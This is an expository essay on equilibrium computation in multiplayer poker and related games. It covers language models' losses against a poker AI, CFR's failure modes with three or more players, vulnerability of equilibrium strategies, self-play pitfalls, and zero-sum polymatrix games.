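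Every model lost. GPT-5.3 did best in the original tests, losing 16 bb/100, while GPT-4 had lost 136. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, later tested newer models and also gave them software that describes the current situation in standard poker terms, retrieves matching advice from a library written by expert players and narrows the choice to reasonable actions. The software cut the losses by 49% to 61%. The table combines results from the two papers.

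| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI (bb/100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with PokerSkill | −8.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | −16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 |
| Slumbot | −19.4 |
| Always folding | −64.6 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |
| Always checking or calling | −241.1 |
| Always going all-in | −380.6 |

Here an equilibrium strategy makes a large profit without knowing anything about its opponents, but it wins far less than a best response would. GTO Wizard AI wins 2.4 big blinds per hand from a bot that always checks or calls. Lisý and Bowling, assuming the same 200-blind stacks, calculated that a best response would win about 50 big blinds per hand from a player who always calls. The near-equilibrium program thus wins roughly a twentieth of what is available from a highly predictable opponent.

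The scores understate the models' weaknesses for the same reason. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards about 2% of the time, which loses money against any opponent. It also mixed its actions much less than equilibrium play requires. For instance, it re-raised an opening raise only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else, so an observant opponent could fold whenever it re-raised. GTO Wizard AI does not look for such patterns or adapt to them, so a loss of 13 bb/100 against it is a poor guide to how much an adaptive opponent would win.

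According to an undated notice on GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard*, the company has tested every major language model and none has won. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead had language models play one another in ten games, including two-player no-limit hold'em, and rated them on the results. These ratings count matches won, so they cannot be converted into big blinds. A model could also raise its rating by exploiting other models' habits while still losing to an equilibrium player.

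## What the algorithm produces with three or more players

With three or more players, CFR may not find an equilibrium, and even if it does, the equilibrium strategy may not protect the player who uses it. Abou Risk and Szafron raised both doubts when they applied the algorithm to three-player poker. There is no proof that CFR finds an equilibrium in such games, but in most measurements on small poker games, its strategies were close to one.

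### Why low regret is no longer enough

The two-player proof replaces the opponent's sequence of strategies with its average. With two opponents, this step can fail because averaging each opponent's strategies separately discards any correlation between them.

Suppose players 1 and 2 each choose heads or tails, and player 3 can either pass or bet that their coins differ. If player 3 passes, no chips change hands. If player 3 bets, the other players each pay player 3 two chips when the coins differ, and player 3 pays each of them one chip when the coins match. During training, players 1 and 2 both choose heads in odd rounds and tails in even rounds, while player 3 always passes. Nobody has any regret, since a bet would have lost two chips every round and the coins made no difference to players 1 and 2. But players 1 and 2 each have an average strategy of choosing heads half the time, and if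 they play these strategies independently, their coins differ half the time. A bet then wins four chips half the time and loses two otherwise, so it gains one chip on average. The three average strategies are therefore not an equilibrium, even though the game is zero-sum.

What low regret does guarantee concerns the training sequence as a whole. Let $\mu$ be the joint distribution that picks one of the $T$ training profiles at random, each with probability $1/T$, and has everyone play their part in it. If every player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, then

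$$\mathbb E_{\sigma\sim\mu}\big[u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i})\big]\le\mathbb E_{\sigma\sim\mu}\big[u_i(\sigma)\big]+\varepsilon$$

for every player $i$ and every fixed strategy $\sigma_i'$. As $\varepsilon$ falls to zero, $\mu$ approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players choose independently of one another, and nothing forces $\mu$ towards it.

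A program cannot take $\mu$ to a new table. MacQueen and Wright compare a correlated equilibrium to traffic controlled by lights, which tell each driver when to go. Self-play has no lights, but all the copies learn from the same history of play, and this can coordinate them too. New opponents do not share that history. The program brings only its *marginal strategy*,

$$s_i^{\mu}(\rho_i)=\sum_{\rho_{-i}}\mu(\rho_i,\rho_{-i}),$$

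which is the overall probability that player $i$ follows each complete plan $\rho_i$, whatever the others do. CFR's average strategy is this marginal, written as probabilities at each information set.

MacQueen and Wright give a two-player example in which the marginals of one coarse correlated equilibrium do badly even against each other. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
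| **a** | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **b** | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |

Let $\mu$ select (a, a) half the time and (b, b) half the time, so that each player averages 0.5. The row player would average 0 by always choosing a and −0.5 by always choosing b, so neither change helps. The same holds for the column player with a and b swapped. Each player's marginal is an even mixture of a and b. If the players sample from their marginals independently, all four cells are equally likely and each player averages −0.25. The row player can now do better by always choosing a, which still earns 0.

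In this game, the payoff for staying has fallen while the value of switching to a is unchanged. This can happen because the payoffs do not add up to a constant. With only two players, the damage depends on how far the game is from zero-sum. Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, proved that if the two payoffs always add up to within $\delta$ of zero and both average regrets are at most $\varepsilon$, the average strategies form a $2(\varepsilon+\delta)$-Nash equilibrium. Two-player poker with a small house fee satisfies the condition on payoffs. The result does not extend to three players, since the average strategies in the coin game violate this bound even though $\delta=0$.

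No known algorithm efficiently finds a Nash equilibrium in every game with three or more players. The problem is PPAD-hard, and complexity theorists doubt that such an algorithm exists. In practice, exact methods become too slow while games are still small. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) reports that one exact method solved three-player Kuhn poker with a four-card deck in 1.1 seconds but had not solved the five-card version after eight hours.

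### Bad play that regret matching removes

A coarse correlated equilibrium may include actions that nobody should ever take. In an example of Gibson's, the row player has three strategies, which earn the following against the column player's a and b:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 2 |
| **C** | −1 | 1 |

C earns one less than B in both columns. Suppose a distribution selects (A, a) half the time, and (B, b) and (C, b) a quarter of the time each. The row player averages 1.25, while the best fixed strategy, B, would average 1. If the column player's payoff is always zero, this distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though it uses C a quarter of the time.

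Gibson showed that regret matching nevertheless drops C. A strategy is *strictly dominated* if some other strategy earns more against everything the opponents can do. Suppose an action always earns at least $\varepsilon$ less than an alternative. After $T$ rounds, its regret total is at least $\varepsilon T$ below the largest total, which grows no faster than $\sqrt T$. The dominated action's total therefore eventually stays negative, and regret matching gives it zero probability. Once all the players have dropped their dominated actions, further actions may be dominated in the smaller game, and regret matching drops those as well.

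Gibson's proof for CFR in a game tree needs two conditions. The opponents must keep bringing play to the information set in question, because otherwise the regrets there stop changing. Information sets where no action has a positive regret total must also become rare, because CFR plays every action equally there, including the bad ones. Gibson could not prove that they become rare, but in two simplified versions of three-player limit hold'em, the program eventually encountered fewer than one per iteration.

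In two-player Kuhn poker, calling a bet with the jack, the lowest card, and folding the king, the highest, are strictly dominated actions. Once both are eliminated, a first player who bets the queen is called by the king and wins the pot from the jack, for an average of (1 − 2)/2 = −1/2. Checking the queen and then calling a bet two-thirds of the time averages at least −1/3, so betting the queen can also be eliminated. In the three-player game, the argument against calling with the jack applies instead to the ten, which is the lowest card.

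Avoiding these three errors still leaves room for much bad play. In two-player Kuhn poker, Gibson tested a strategy that avoids them and otherwise chooses at random. It broke even against three equilibrium strategies, and in a six-entrant tournament it won slightly more than they did by beating the weaker entrants. But it bluffs with the jack as often as it bets with the king, so an opponent who always calls its bets with the queen would average 0 on those calls, compared with −1 against an equilibrium player.

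Regret matching may also keep an action that is only *weakly* dominated, meaning that it never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. Gibson (2014), in *Regret Minimization in Games*, gives an example in which the row player earns these amounts:

| | B | I |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 1 |
| **W** | 2 | 0 |
| **S** | 0 | 0 |

The column player earns 1 for choosing B against A or S, or I against W, and nothing otherwise. Both players start by choosing at random with equal probabilities. The row player's regrets are then 2/3 for A, 1/6 for W and −5/6 for S, so the next strategy is A with probability 4/5 and W with probability 1/5. The column player's regret is positive only for B, so that player always chooses B from the second round on. A and W then both earn 2, so their regrets stop changing and the row player keeps choosing W a fifth of the time. This doesn't lower the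 row player's payoff in training, but against a new opponent who plays I, W earns 0 and A earns 1.

Averaging can also produce a strictly dominated strategy. Suppose player 1 earns 1 for matching A with a or B with b, loses 2 for a mismatch, and earns 0 for choosing C. Player 2's payoff is always zero. If play alternates between (A, a) and (B, b), player 1 earns 1 every round and has no regret. But player 1's average strategy is half A and half B, which earns −0.5 whatever player 2 does, less than the 0 from C. Gibson therefore suggested that programs for three or more players use the strategy from the final iteration instead of the average. This halves the memory CFR needs, and in three-player limit hold'em the final strategy reached strong play sooner than the average did.

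### Measured distance from equilibrium

The theory does not establish how large the best-response gap is in practice. *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create a Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agent*, a master's thesis by Abou Risk (2009), reported the first measurements. Abou Risk ran CFR for $10^8$ iterations to produce a three-player profile. For each seat, he then fixed the other two strategies, ran CFR for another $10^8$ iterations to find a best response, and walked the whole game tree to calculate how much that player gained by switching to it.

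In three-player Kuhn poker, no seat gained more than 0.0045 antes per hand. In Leduc poker, the three seats gained 0.119, 0.130 and 0.111, and Abou Risk and Szafron concluded that CFR had not found an equilibrium. Thirteen years later, MacQueen and Wright got a very different result for Leduc poker, using 30 random initial settings for CFR and 900 for CFR+, and calculating exact best responses with linear programming. The table gives the largest gain for any seat, in antes per hand. For MacQueen and Wright, this is the largest gain across all their runs.

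| Three-player game | Algorithm | Iterations | Best-response gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, four cards | CFR | 100,000,000 | 0.0045 | Abou Risk and Szafron |
| Leduc | CFR | 100,000,000 | 0.130 | Abou Risk and Szafron |
| Leduc | CFR | 10,000 | 0.017 | MacQueen and Wright |
| Leduc | CFR+ | 1,000 | 0.013 | MacQueen and Wright |

MacQueen and Wright do not explain the discrepancy, but Abou Risk's way of measuring the gap cannot have caused it. He used CFR to find best responses, which makes them only approximate. An approximate best response can't earn more than an exact one, so his method could only have understated the gap.

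Sampling noise may have contributed to the gap of 0.130, but it seems unlikely to explain the gap on its own. According to Gibson, Abou Risk's hold'em programs used a version of CFR that considers one random deal per iteration. If the Leduc program did the same, its strategy would contain some noise. But there are only 1,680 ways to deal three private cards and one shared card from eight, so $10^8$ iterations would have covered each of them about 60,000 times.

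The length of the runs may matter more, because with three players the gap can grow again as CFR continues. Ganzfried saw this in three-player Kuhn poker with five cards, where CFR did extremely well for several hundred iterations and then became significantly worse. Perhaps Abou Risk's much longer run moved away from a better strategy it had found earlier. Measuring the gap throughout a run of $10^8$ iterations in Leduc would show whether this happened.

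Ganzfried was comparing CFR with a new algorithm, *projected exploitability descent*, which tries to reduce the players' incentives to deviate directly. It minimises the sum of what each player could gain by switching,

$$\Phi(\sigma)=\sum_i\Big[\max_{\sigma_i'}u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma)\Big],$$

which is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. On each iteration the algorithm finds every player's best response, takes a small step that should lower the sum, and replaces the result with the nearest valid strategies. The sum changes more smoothly than the largest single gain, which makes the steps more reliable. In the five-card game, minimising the sum left a best-response gap of 0.0016 after 20,000 iterations, while minimising the gap itself left 0.0236. The method has no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium either, since it can settle at a point where no small step helps.

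In the five-card game, the new algorithm improved slowly and almost without interruption, while CFR got worse. With six cards, it did worse throughout the run than both CFR and fictitious play, an older method in which each player responds to the average of the others' past strategies. Ganzfried got the best results by running fictitious play for 1,000 iterations and then switching to the new algorithm, which brought the gap below 0.0001. This combination can't yet be used for larger games because it has to store every player's possible sequences of actions explicitly, and three-player Leduc is already too large for that.

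### From toy games to six-player hold'em

These results show that CFR can get close to equilibrium with three players, but they are a poor basis for estimating the gap in six-player hold'em. Two groups measured gaps in three-player Leduc that differ by a factor of almost eight, and adding one card to Kuhn poker changed which algorithm did best. Abou Risk and Szafron could not calculate best responses even in a simplified three-player limit game, so nobody can check a six-player no-limit strategy that way.

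Good results in poker may also be due more to the game than to the algorithm. Ganzfried cites earlier experiments in which regret matching was poor at finding equilibria, both in games with random payoffs and in a standard collection of test games. MacQueen and Wright suspect that multi-player hold'em between good players can nearly be broken down into games between pairs of players, but they could test this only in Leduc. Gibson's results on dominated actions offer limited reassurance for hold'em, since they apply to the simplified game that the program solves and not to the full one.

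Separate training runs can produce different profiles even when each has a small gap. MacQueen and Wright compared the CFR+ profiles for Leduc in batches of 30, using how often each possible course of a hand occurred. Every profile was within 0.013 of equilibrium, but in a typical batch the two least similar profiles differed by 0.22 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

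## Why an equilibrium strategy does not protect its player at a larger table

Suppose a program has found an exact Nash equilibrium of a three-player game and plays its part in it. No opponent gains by leaving the equilibrium alone, but an opponent may leave it anyway, or may never have been playing it. In a two-player zero-sum game this would be harmless, because an opponent can only take from the equilibrium player what it gains itself. With three players the payoffs still sum to zero, so when player 2 changes strategy, the changes in payoff satisfy

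$$\Delta u_1=-\Delta u_2-\Delta u_3.$$

In equilibrium $\Delta u_2$ is at most zero, but $\Delta u_3$ can take any value. If player 3 gains more than player 2 loses, player 1 loses the difference. When Facebook AI announced the six-player poker program Pluribus, it acknowledged that a player can lose while playing an exact equilibrium strategy if there are more than two players.

MacQueen and Wright call the size of the possible loss the player's *vulnerability*:

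$$\text{Vul}_i(\sigma)=u_i(\sigma)-\min_{\sigma_{-i}'}u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}').$$

Player $i$'s vulnerability is how far its payoff can fall if it keeps its strategy and the others change theirs. An equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game has a vulnerability of zero. Vulnerability can also be measured against a smaller set of opponent strategies, such as those that other programs might learn by self-play.

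### Opponents who play a different equilibrium

*Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a three-player majority game in which each player chooses 0 or 1. If all three choose the same number, nobody wins or loses. Otherwise, the two players in the majority earn 1/2 each and the third loses 1. All three choosing 0 is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone loses 1, and so is all three choosing 1. A player who has learned to choose 0 therefore loses 1 in every round against two opponents who have learned to choose 1, even though all three are playing equilibrium strategies.

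The opponents need not be so firmly committed. Suppose each chooses 1 with probability $p$, independently of the other. A player who always chooses 0 is in the majority when the opponents differ and loses when both choose 1, for an average of

$$\tfrac12\cdot 2p(1-p)-p^2=p(1-2p).$$

Always choosing 1 earns $(1-p)(2p-1)$ by the same reasoning. At $p=0.51$, always choosing 0 earns −0.0102 and always choosing 1 earns +0.0098. The game has a third equilibrium, in which everyone tosses a fair coin. A player who does this earns −0.0002 against these opponents and can never profit against two opponents who share a strategy.

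In a three-player game, an equilibrium strategy may not protect its player even if the payoffs sum to zero. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018), in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*, illustrate this with a couple choosing between the opera and a football match. The wife earns 3 and the husband 2 if both go to the opera, she earns 2 and he earns 3 if both go to the football, and both earn nothing if they go to different places. Every equilibrium gives each of them at least 1.2. But if she follows the opera equilibrium and he follows the football one, they go to different places and earn nothing. Adding a third player who makes no choices and loses whatever the couple earns makes this a three-player zero-sum game in which the same thing can happen.

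The Lemonade Stand Game has many more equilibria, and players may each follow a different one. *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes an island with twelve places for a stand, arranged like the numbers on a clock. Three players choose places at the same time, and each earns the sum of the distances to its neighbours on either side. The payoffs always total 24, so an equal share is 8. Spacing the stands four places apart gives everyone 8 and is an equilibrium, but so is every rotation of that arrangement. If three players each pick a rotation independently, they may end up at 12, 1 and 2 o'clock, where the player in the middle earns 2 and the others earn 11 each. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built Pluribus, cite a version of this game as a reason to doubt that playing an equilibrium is wise with more than two players, even if one could compute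 it.

### Value that moves between opponents

A poker player may also lose money because an opponent makes a mistake. Suppose one card is still to come in a hand of limit hold'em, the pot holds six bets, and there will be no betting after the last card. Alice has the best hand and bets. Bob calls with a flush draw, which wins on 9 of the 42 unseen cards. Carol has a weak pair that wins on 4 of them. If Carol calls, she pays one bet for a 4-in-42 chance of winning eight, which costs her 6/42 of a bet on average. Her call also reduces Alice's expected share of the pot from 33/42 of eight bets to 29/42 of nine, a loss of 3/42 of a bet. Bob gains the 9/42 that Alice and Carol lose. If Alice and Carol were the only players in the hand, Alice would gain everything Carol lost by her mistake.

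Value can even move between players while everybody remains in equilibrium. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, derived the exact equilibria mentioned earlier. Avoiding outright errors fixes 21 of the 48 probabilities that make up a profile. In the equilibria they found, the first player always checks at the start and has no freedom at all. The third player has some choice about which weak card to bluff with. The second player decides how often to bet weak cards after the first player checks. Let $\beta$ be the larger of its betting probabilities with the ten and the jack, which can be at most 1/4. The payoffs, in antes per hand, are

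$$u_1=-\frac{1}{24}\Big(\frac12+\beta\Big),\qquad u_2=-\frac{1}{48},\qquad u_3=\frac{1}{24}(1+\beta).$$

By raising $\beta$ from 0 to 1/4, the second player increases the first player's loss from 0.021 to 0.031 and the third player's profit from 0.042 to 0.052. Its own payoff does not change. (Abou Risk and Szafron's approximate strategies had given the third player 0.096, well above this range. Either equilibria exist outside the family or the two calculations differ in some way.)

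In the simplest case, the second player never bets the ten and the third player bluffs with half its jacks. The table shows each player's total payoff over the six ways of dealing the other two cards.

| Second player's card and action | First player | Second player | Third player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, checks | 3 | −6 | 3 |
| Jack, bets | 4 | −6 | 2 |
| King, checks | −6 | 13 | −7 |
| King, bets | −7 | 13 | −6 |

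The second player does equally well by betting or checking with either the jack or the king. Betting the jack helps the first player, and betting the king hurts the first player by the same amount. But the second player has to bet the king twice as often as the jack, since otherwise the first player would gain by always calling or always folding with the queen. The first player therefore loses overall.

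Rotating the seats does not necessarily cancel this out. Suppose three players sit in a fixed order, take turns to act first, and play exact equilibrium strategies in every seat. Alice loses money when her left-hand neighbour bluffs from the second seat, because she then sits first, and gains when her right-hand neighbour does so, because she then sits third. If her left-hand neighbour uses $\beta=1/4$ and her right-hand neighbour uses $\beta=0$, Alice loses 1/288 of an ante per hand on average. The left-hand neighbour breaks even, and the right-hand neighbour wins what Alice loses.

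A player can also lose more when the players' strategies come from different members of the family. In one subfamily, the third player bluffs with half its tens, so the second player can sometimes call with the jack at no cost. In another, the third player bluffs with jacks. If the second player holds the jack, a third player who bets must have the king, so calling always loses. In an example from Szafron and colleagues, this mismatch increases the second player's loss by half, to 0.031 antes per hand. They also find that the safe choices are for the second player to bet the ten and the jack equally often and for the third never to bluff with the ten. These choices give each seat its best worst-case result, but only if the opponents also play strategies from the family.

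Opponents who leave the equilibrium family can do more damage without reducing their own payoffs. In the equilibrium with $\beta=0$, the third player bluffs with half its jacks after two checks. If it instead bluffs with every ten and jack, its own payoff over all 24 deals stays at 1/24, but the first player's falls from −1/48 to −1/12, and the second player gains the difference of 1/16 of an ante. The first player's equilibrium strategy folds the queen to all these bets, while the second player keeps calling with its king and half its queens and so catches many of the bluffs. This transfer is six times as large as the largest one within the family. A first player who noticed the bluffing and called with every queen, instead of keeping to its equilibrium strategy, would earn +1/12.

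Such transfers also occur in an even smaller three-player poker game. *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (Billingham, 2017) finds all of that game's equilibria and shows that, once the pot is large enough, one player can move profit between the other two without changing its own profit.

### Opponents who hold a player down together

In the majority game, no strategy guarantees a player an expected payoff above −1/2. A player who chooses 0 with probability $\alpha$ loses $\alpha$ on average against two opponents who both choose 1, and $1-\alpha$ against two who both choose 0. At least one of these losses is 1/2 or more. A player who flips a fair coin gets −1/2 on average in the worst case, so the maxmin value is −1/2, while every player earns 0 in each of the three equilibria described above.

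Reversing the sign of every payoff gives a minority game, in which the odd one out earns 1 and the other two lose 1/2 each. In this game, one opponent can always choose 0 while the other always chooses 1. The third player must match one of them, so it loses 1/2 in every round even if it knows what they will do.

The opponents may simply be acting in their own interest. If they choose different numbers while the third player tosses a fair coin, each opponent averages 1/4 and would average −1/4 after switching to the other's number. The third player earns −1/2 with either number, so the three strategies form an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, all three players toss a coin and average 0. A player who tosses a coin is therefore following an equilibrium strategy in both cases, and the opponents' choices determine whether it averages 0 or −1/2.

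Buck, Babyak and colleagues (2024), in *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker*, separate the effects of coordination and knowledge. In a symmetric zero-sum game, let $V_S$ be the payoff to which the opponents can hold a player if they share their random choices, for example by acting on the same coin toss. Let $V_A$ be the payoff to which they can hold it if they agree on probabilities beforehand but then randomise separately, and the player responds as well as possible. Then

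$$V_S\le V_A\le 0,$$

where 0 is the payoff of the symmetric equilibrium. The majority game has $V_S=-1/2$ and $V_A=0$. (Buck and colleagues use stakes twice as high.) In the minority game both values are −1/2.

A player who must commit to a fixed strategy can guarantee only $V_S$, whether or not the opponents can coordinate. Against any fixed strategy, some combination of pure strategies does the most harm, and opponents who know the fixed strategy can play that combination without shared randomness. Coordination matters only when the player can learn the opponents' strategies and respond.

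Poker offers similar opportunities. In three-player Kuhn poker, let the first player keep its equilibrium strategy and the third player bluff with every ten and jack, as before. Now let the second player also bet every king, never bet anything else, and call with every queen after the first player folds. The first player then loses 1/8 of an ante per hand:

| Strategies of the other two players | First player | Second player | Third player |
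|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with $\beta=0$ | −0.021 | −0.021 | 0.042 |
| Third player always bluffs | −0.083 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Second player changes as well | −0.125 | 0.042 | 0.083 |

Both opponents earn more than in equilibrium by using crude strategies that require no signals during play. Equilibrium only rules out gains by one player changing strategy alone, so it does not protect against two opponents who both change theirs.

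Theorists study the extreme case as *adversarial team games*. *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* (Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, 2026) describes these as games where a team shares an objective but its members cannot coordinate their actions. Players at a poker table normally have no shared objective. Still, the Lemonade Stand competitions of 2009 and 2010 suggest that independently written programs can learn to cooperate through their moves. If two players set up opposite each other, the third earns 6 wherever it goes, and the pair split the other 18. Nine teams entered each year, and matches lasted 100 rounds. Random play would put two stands opposite each other in 22.9% of rounds, but this happened in 67.6% of rounds in 2009 and 96.7% in 2010.

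The bots did not usually try to push the third player's score lower. A player can guarantee itself an average of 6 by choosing a place at random. Zinkevich and colleagues found that somebody earned less than 6 in only 14.8% of rounds in 2009 and 1.6% in 2010, compared with 41.7% under random play. In a trial before the competition, a bot that never moved beat a variety of sophisticated programs, presumably because the other bots could easily choose the place opposite it.

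### No strategy secures an equal share in every game

Ge and colleagues ask when a player in a symmetric game can secure an equal share, which is zero if the game is zero-sum. Their two impossibility results are about different kinds of opponents.

In some symmetric zero-sum games, no strategy earns an equal share against opponents whose strategies are fixed but differ from one another (Proposition 4.1). The proof uses the minority game. If one opponent always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the player loses 1/2 whatever it does.

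Proposition 4.2 concerns opponents who all use the same strategy but may change it adversarially from round to round. The proof uses the majority game. In each round, both opponents choose the action that the player is less likely to choose, so the player again loses at least 1/2 on average.

If the opponents all use the same strategy and the player knows what it is, the player can always get an equal share by copying it. Everyone then plays identically, so by symmetry everyone has an expected payoff of zero. Often the player can do better. The table gives the most a player can guarantee in the two games, assuming that the opponents randomise independently.

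| Game and opponents | Player commits first | Player knows the opponents' strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, opponents may differ | −1/2 | 0 |
| Majority, opponents identical | −1/2 | 0 |
| Minority, opponents may differ | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Minority, opponents identical | 0 | 0 |

An equilibrium strategy computed before play belongs in the middle column, where only one of the four entries is zero.

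Real opponents rarely all play the same strategy, but Ge and colleagues show that choosing them at random can have much the same effect. If a player meets $n-1$ opponents drawn at random from a pool of $N$, its expected payoff differs by at most $2(n-2)^2/N$ from its payoff against $n-1$ copies of the pool's average strategy, with payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1. For example, a large pool for the three-player minority game might be half players who always choose 0 and half players who always choose 1. A player who tosses a coin loses 1/2 when it faces one opponent of each kind and earns 1/2 on average when both opponents are of the same kind. The two cases are about equally common, so its expected payoff is close to zero.

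This bound is too loose to be of much use in poker. In a six-player game with stacks of 100 big blinds, a player can win up to 500 big blinds in a hand, so the bound is about 16,000/$N$ big blinds per hand. The pool would need about 320,000 members to lower the bound to 5 big blinds per 100 hands, roughly what strong professionals win. Random seating also does not protect a player who always meets the same five people.

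### Self-play that finds the wrong equilibrium

Ge and colleagues then tested whether self-play earns an equal share in the favourable case of identical, unchanging opponents. They compared three kinds of self-play, modelled on programs for poker, mahjong and Diplomacy. One started from scratch, another from a copy of the opponents' strategy, and the third from the same copy with a penalty for moving away from it. Each adjusted its play with Hedge, a no-regret algorithm that gives more probability to actions that have done well. For comparison, they ran Hedge directly against the opponents' known strategy.

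In the majority game, the opponents chose 1 with probability 0.51. Self-play from scratch ended up always choosing 0 in 52 of 100 runs and always choosing 1 in the rest. When self-play started from the opponents' strategy, 48% of runs still ended at 0, and 42% did so even with the strongest penalty for leaving that strategy. Playing against copies of itself, the program earned nothing extra for choosing 1 over 0, so it reached one equilibrium or the other by chance. Hedge trained against the actual opponents chose 1 every time.

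The second game has 30 players, who each choose A, B or C. If more than six choose A, then B beats A and A beats C. Otherwise C beats B and B beats A. Each player who chooses the top action collects one point, taken in equal shares from everyone who did not choose it. Each player who chooses the middle action also collects one point, taken from those who chose the bottom action. The 29 opponents chose A with probability 0.399, B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.001.

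B is better than A under either rule, so programs in self-play stopped choosing A. Once few copies chose A, the second rule applied and C became the best action. Every version of self-play settled on always choosing C, which is an equilibrium and gives each player zero when everyone does it. Against the actual opponents, about 12 of whom chose A in a typical game, a lone player choosing C had to give a point to each of the 12 as well as its share of the points for B. It lost 12.67 points per game. Hedge, which had access to the opponents' strategy, always chose B and earned 1.00.

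Learning against known opponents gave no lasting protection either. In the majority game, a player who always chooses 1 loses 1 per round once both opponents switch to 0. Ge and colleagues found that adversarial opponents could easily exploit every strategy in the experiments, including those learned with Hedge.

### Does poker behave like these games?

A defender of self-play in poker can object that these games were built to make it fail. Ge and colleagues write that a "carefully designed" structure can give an equilibrium a negative payoff against the chosen opponents. The 30-player game has a threshold that reverses the ranking of the actions, and one player can end up paying a dozen others. In the majority game, the opponents' play was almost exactly on the boundary between two equilibria, and the resulting loss was only about 0.01 per round. The experiments also tested only the basic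 learning procedures of the poker, mahjong and Diplomacy programs, without the search that some of them perform during play.

The reply is right about the impossibility results. They rule out any guarantee that covers every symmetric game, but a single counterexample is enough to prove that, and it does not show how large the losses are in poker. Buck and colleagues proved that $V_A=0$ in continuous Guts, a three-player poker game, so opponents who randomise separately cannot force a loss on a player who knows their strategies and responds well. A fixed strategy still cannot guarantee zero in that game.

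Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales tested an equilibrium strategy for three-player Kuhn poker against realistic opponents, ten programs from a class project that included neural networks, rule-based players and opponent modellers. They chose the strategy from Szafron and colleagues' family of equilibrium strategies because its worst case was good relative to the others. Every group of three played 180,000 hands, with duplicated cards and all six seating orders. The equilibrium player finished first, winning about 0.035 antes per hand, while the runner-up won about 0.031.

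That result supports equilibrium play against ordinary opponents, with some reservations. The published totals for the 11 players add up to −177,000 chips instead of zero, and the winner led by only 27,000, so the order at the top is uncertain. One very weak program also lost 956,000 chips, more than three times the winner's profit. Opponents at the table share such a player's losses, so an equilibrium player can finish ahead without being safe from the other two.

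The transfers in Kuhn poker arise from ordinary bluffing and calling, and Szafron and colleagues found the game's equilibria by studying CFR's solutions, so the transfers can't be dismissed as products of a contrived game. Their size depends heavily on the other players' strategies. A neighbour who stays in equilibrium can cost the first player 0.01 antes per hand, while the two crude strategies described above cost it 0.10. No comparable calculation exists for six-player hold'em.

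## Game structure that limits the loss

In the majority game, the harm one opponent does to a player depends on what the other opponent chooses. A player who picks 0 loses 1 if both opponents pick 1, but earns 1/2 if only one of them does. If a multi-player game nearly splits into separate contests between pairs, this dependence mostly disappears and part of the two-player guarantee holds again. That could explain why self-play has done well in multi-player poker even though no general theorem supports it.

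### Games that split into pairs

In a *polymatrix game*, each pair of players plays a two-player game of its own, though some pairs may have nothing at stake. A player has to use the same strategy in all its pairwise games, and its payoff is the sum of what it earns in them:

$$u_i(\sigma)=\sum_{j\neq i}u_{ij}(\sigma_i,\sigma_j).$$

*Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* (Cai, Candogan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a game in which evaders each choose an exit and inspectors each check one exit in their own area. An evader who gets away earns 1, and an inspector earns 1 for each evader they catch. The payoffs always add up to the number of evaders, so the whole game is constant-sum, although the separate games between one evader and one inspector are not. Cai and colleagues proved that in any constant-sum polymatrix game, payoffs can be moved between the pairwise games until each of them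 is constant-sum, without changing any player's total payoff. The rest of this section assumes that form.

Averaging the players' strategies separately does no damage in such a game. Each term of the sum involves only one opponent, so player $i$'s payoff depends on how often each opponent takes each action and not on whether two opponents tend to act together. If $\mu$ is the joint distribution from training and $s^\mu$ the profile of marginal strategies, then for every fixed strategy $\sigma_i'$

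$$\mathbb E_{\sigma\sim\mu}\big[u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i})\big]=u_i(\sigma_i',s^\mu_{-i}).$$

If every player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, player $i$ can earn at most $\varepsilon$ more than its average training payoff by best responding to the others' marginals. The average training payoffs of all $n$ players add up to the game's constant, and so do their payoffs when they all play their marginal strategies. The players' gains from switching from their marginal strategies to best responses therefore total at most $n\varepsilon$. Each gain is at least zero, so no player can gain more than $n\varepsilon$ by switching alone. With two players, this is the familiar $2\varepsilon$ theorem.

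This argument does not apply to the earlier coin game, in which player 3 bets that two other players' coins differ, because no sum of pairwise payoffs can express whether two other people's coins match. In constant-sum polymatrix games, every coarse correlated equilibrium yields a Nash equilibrium, and linear programming finds one efficiently. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) extends the first of these results to games that move through a series of states, if a single player controls the transition out of each state.

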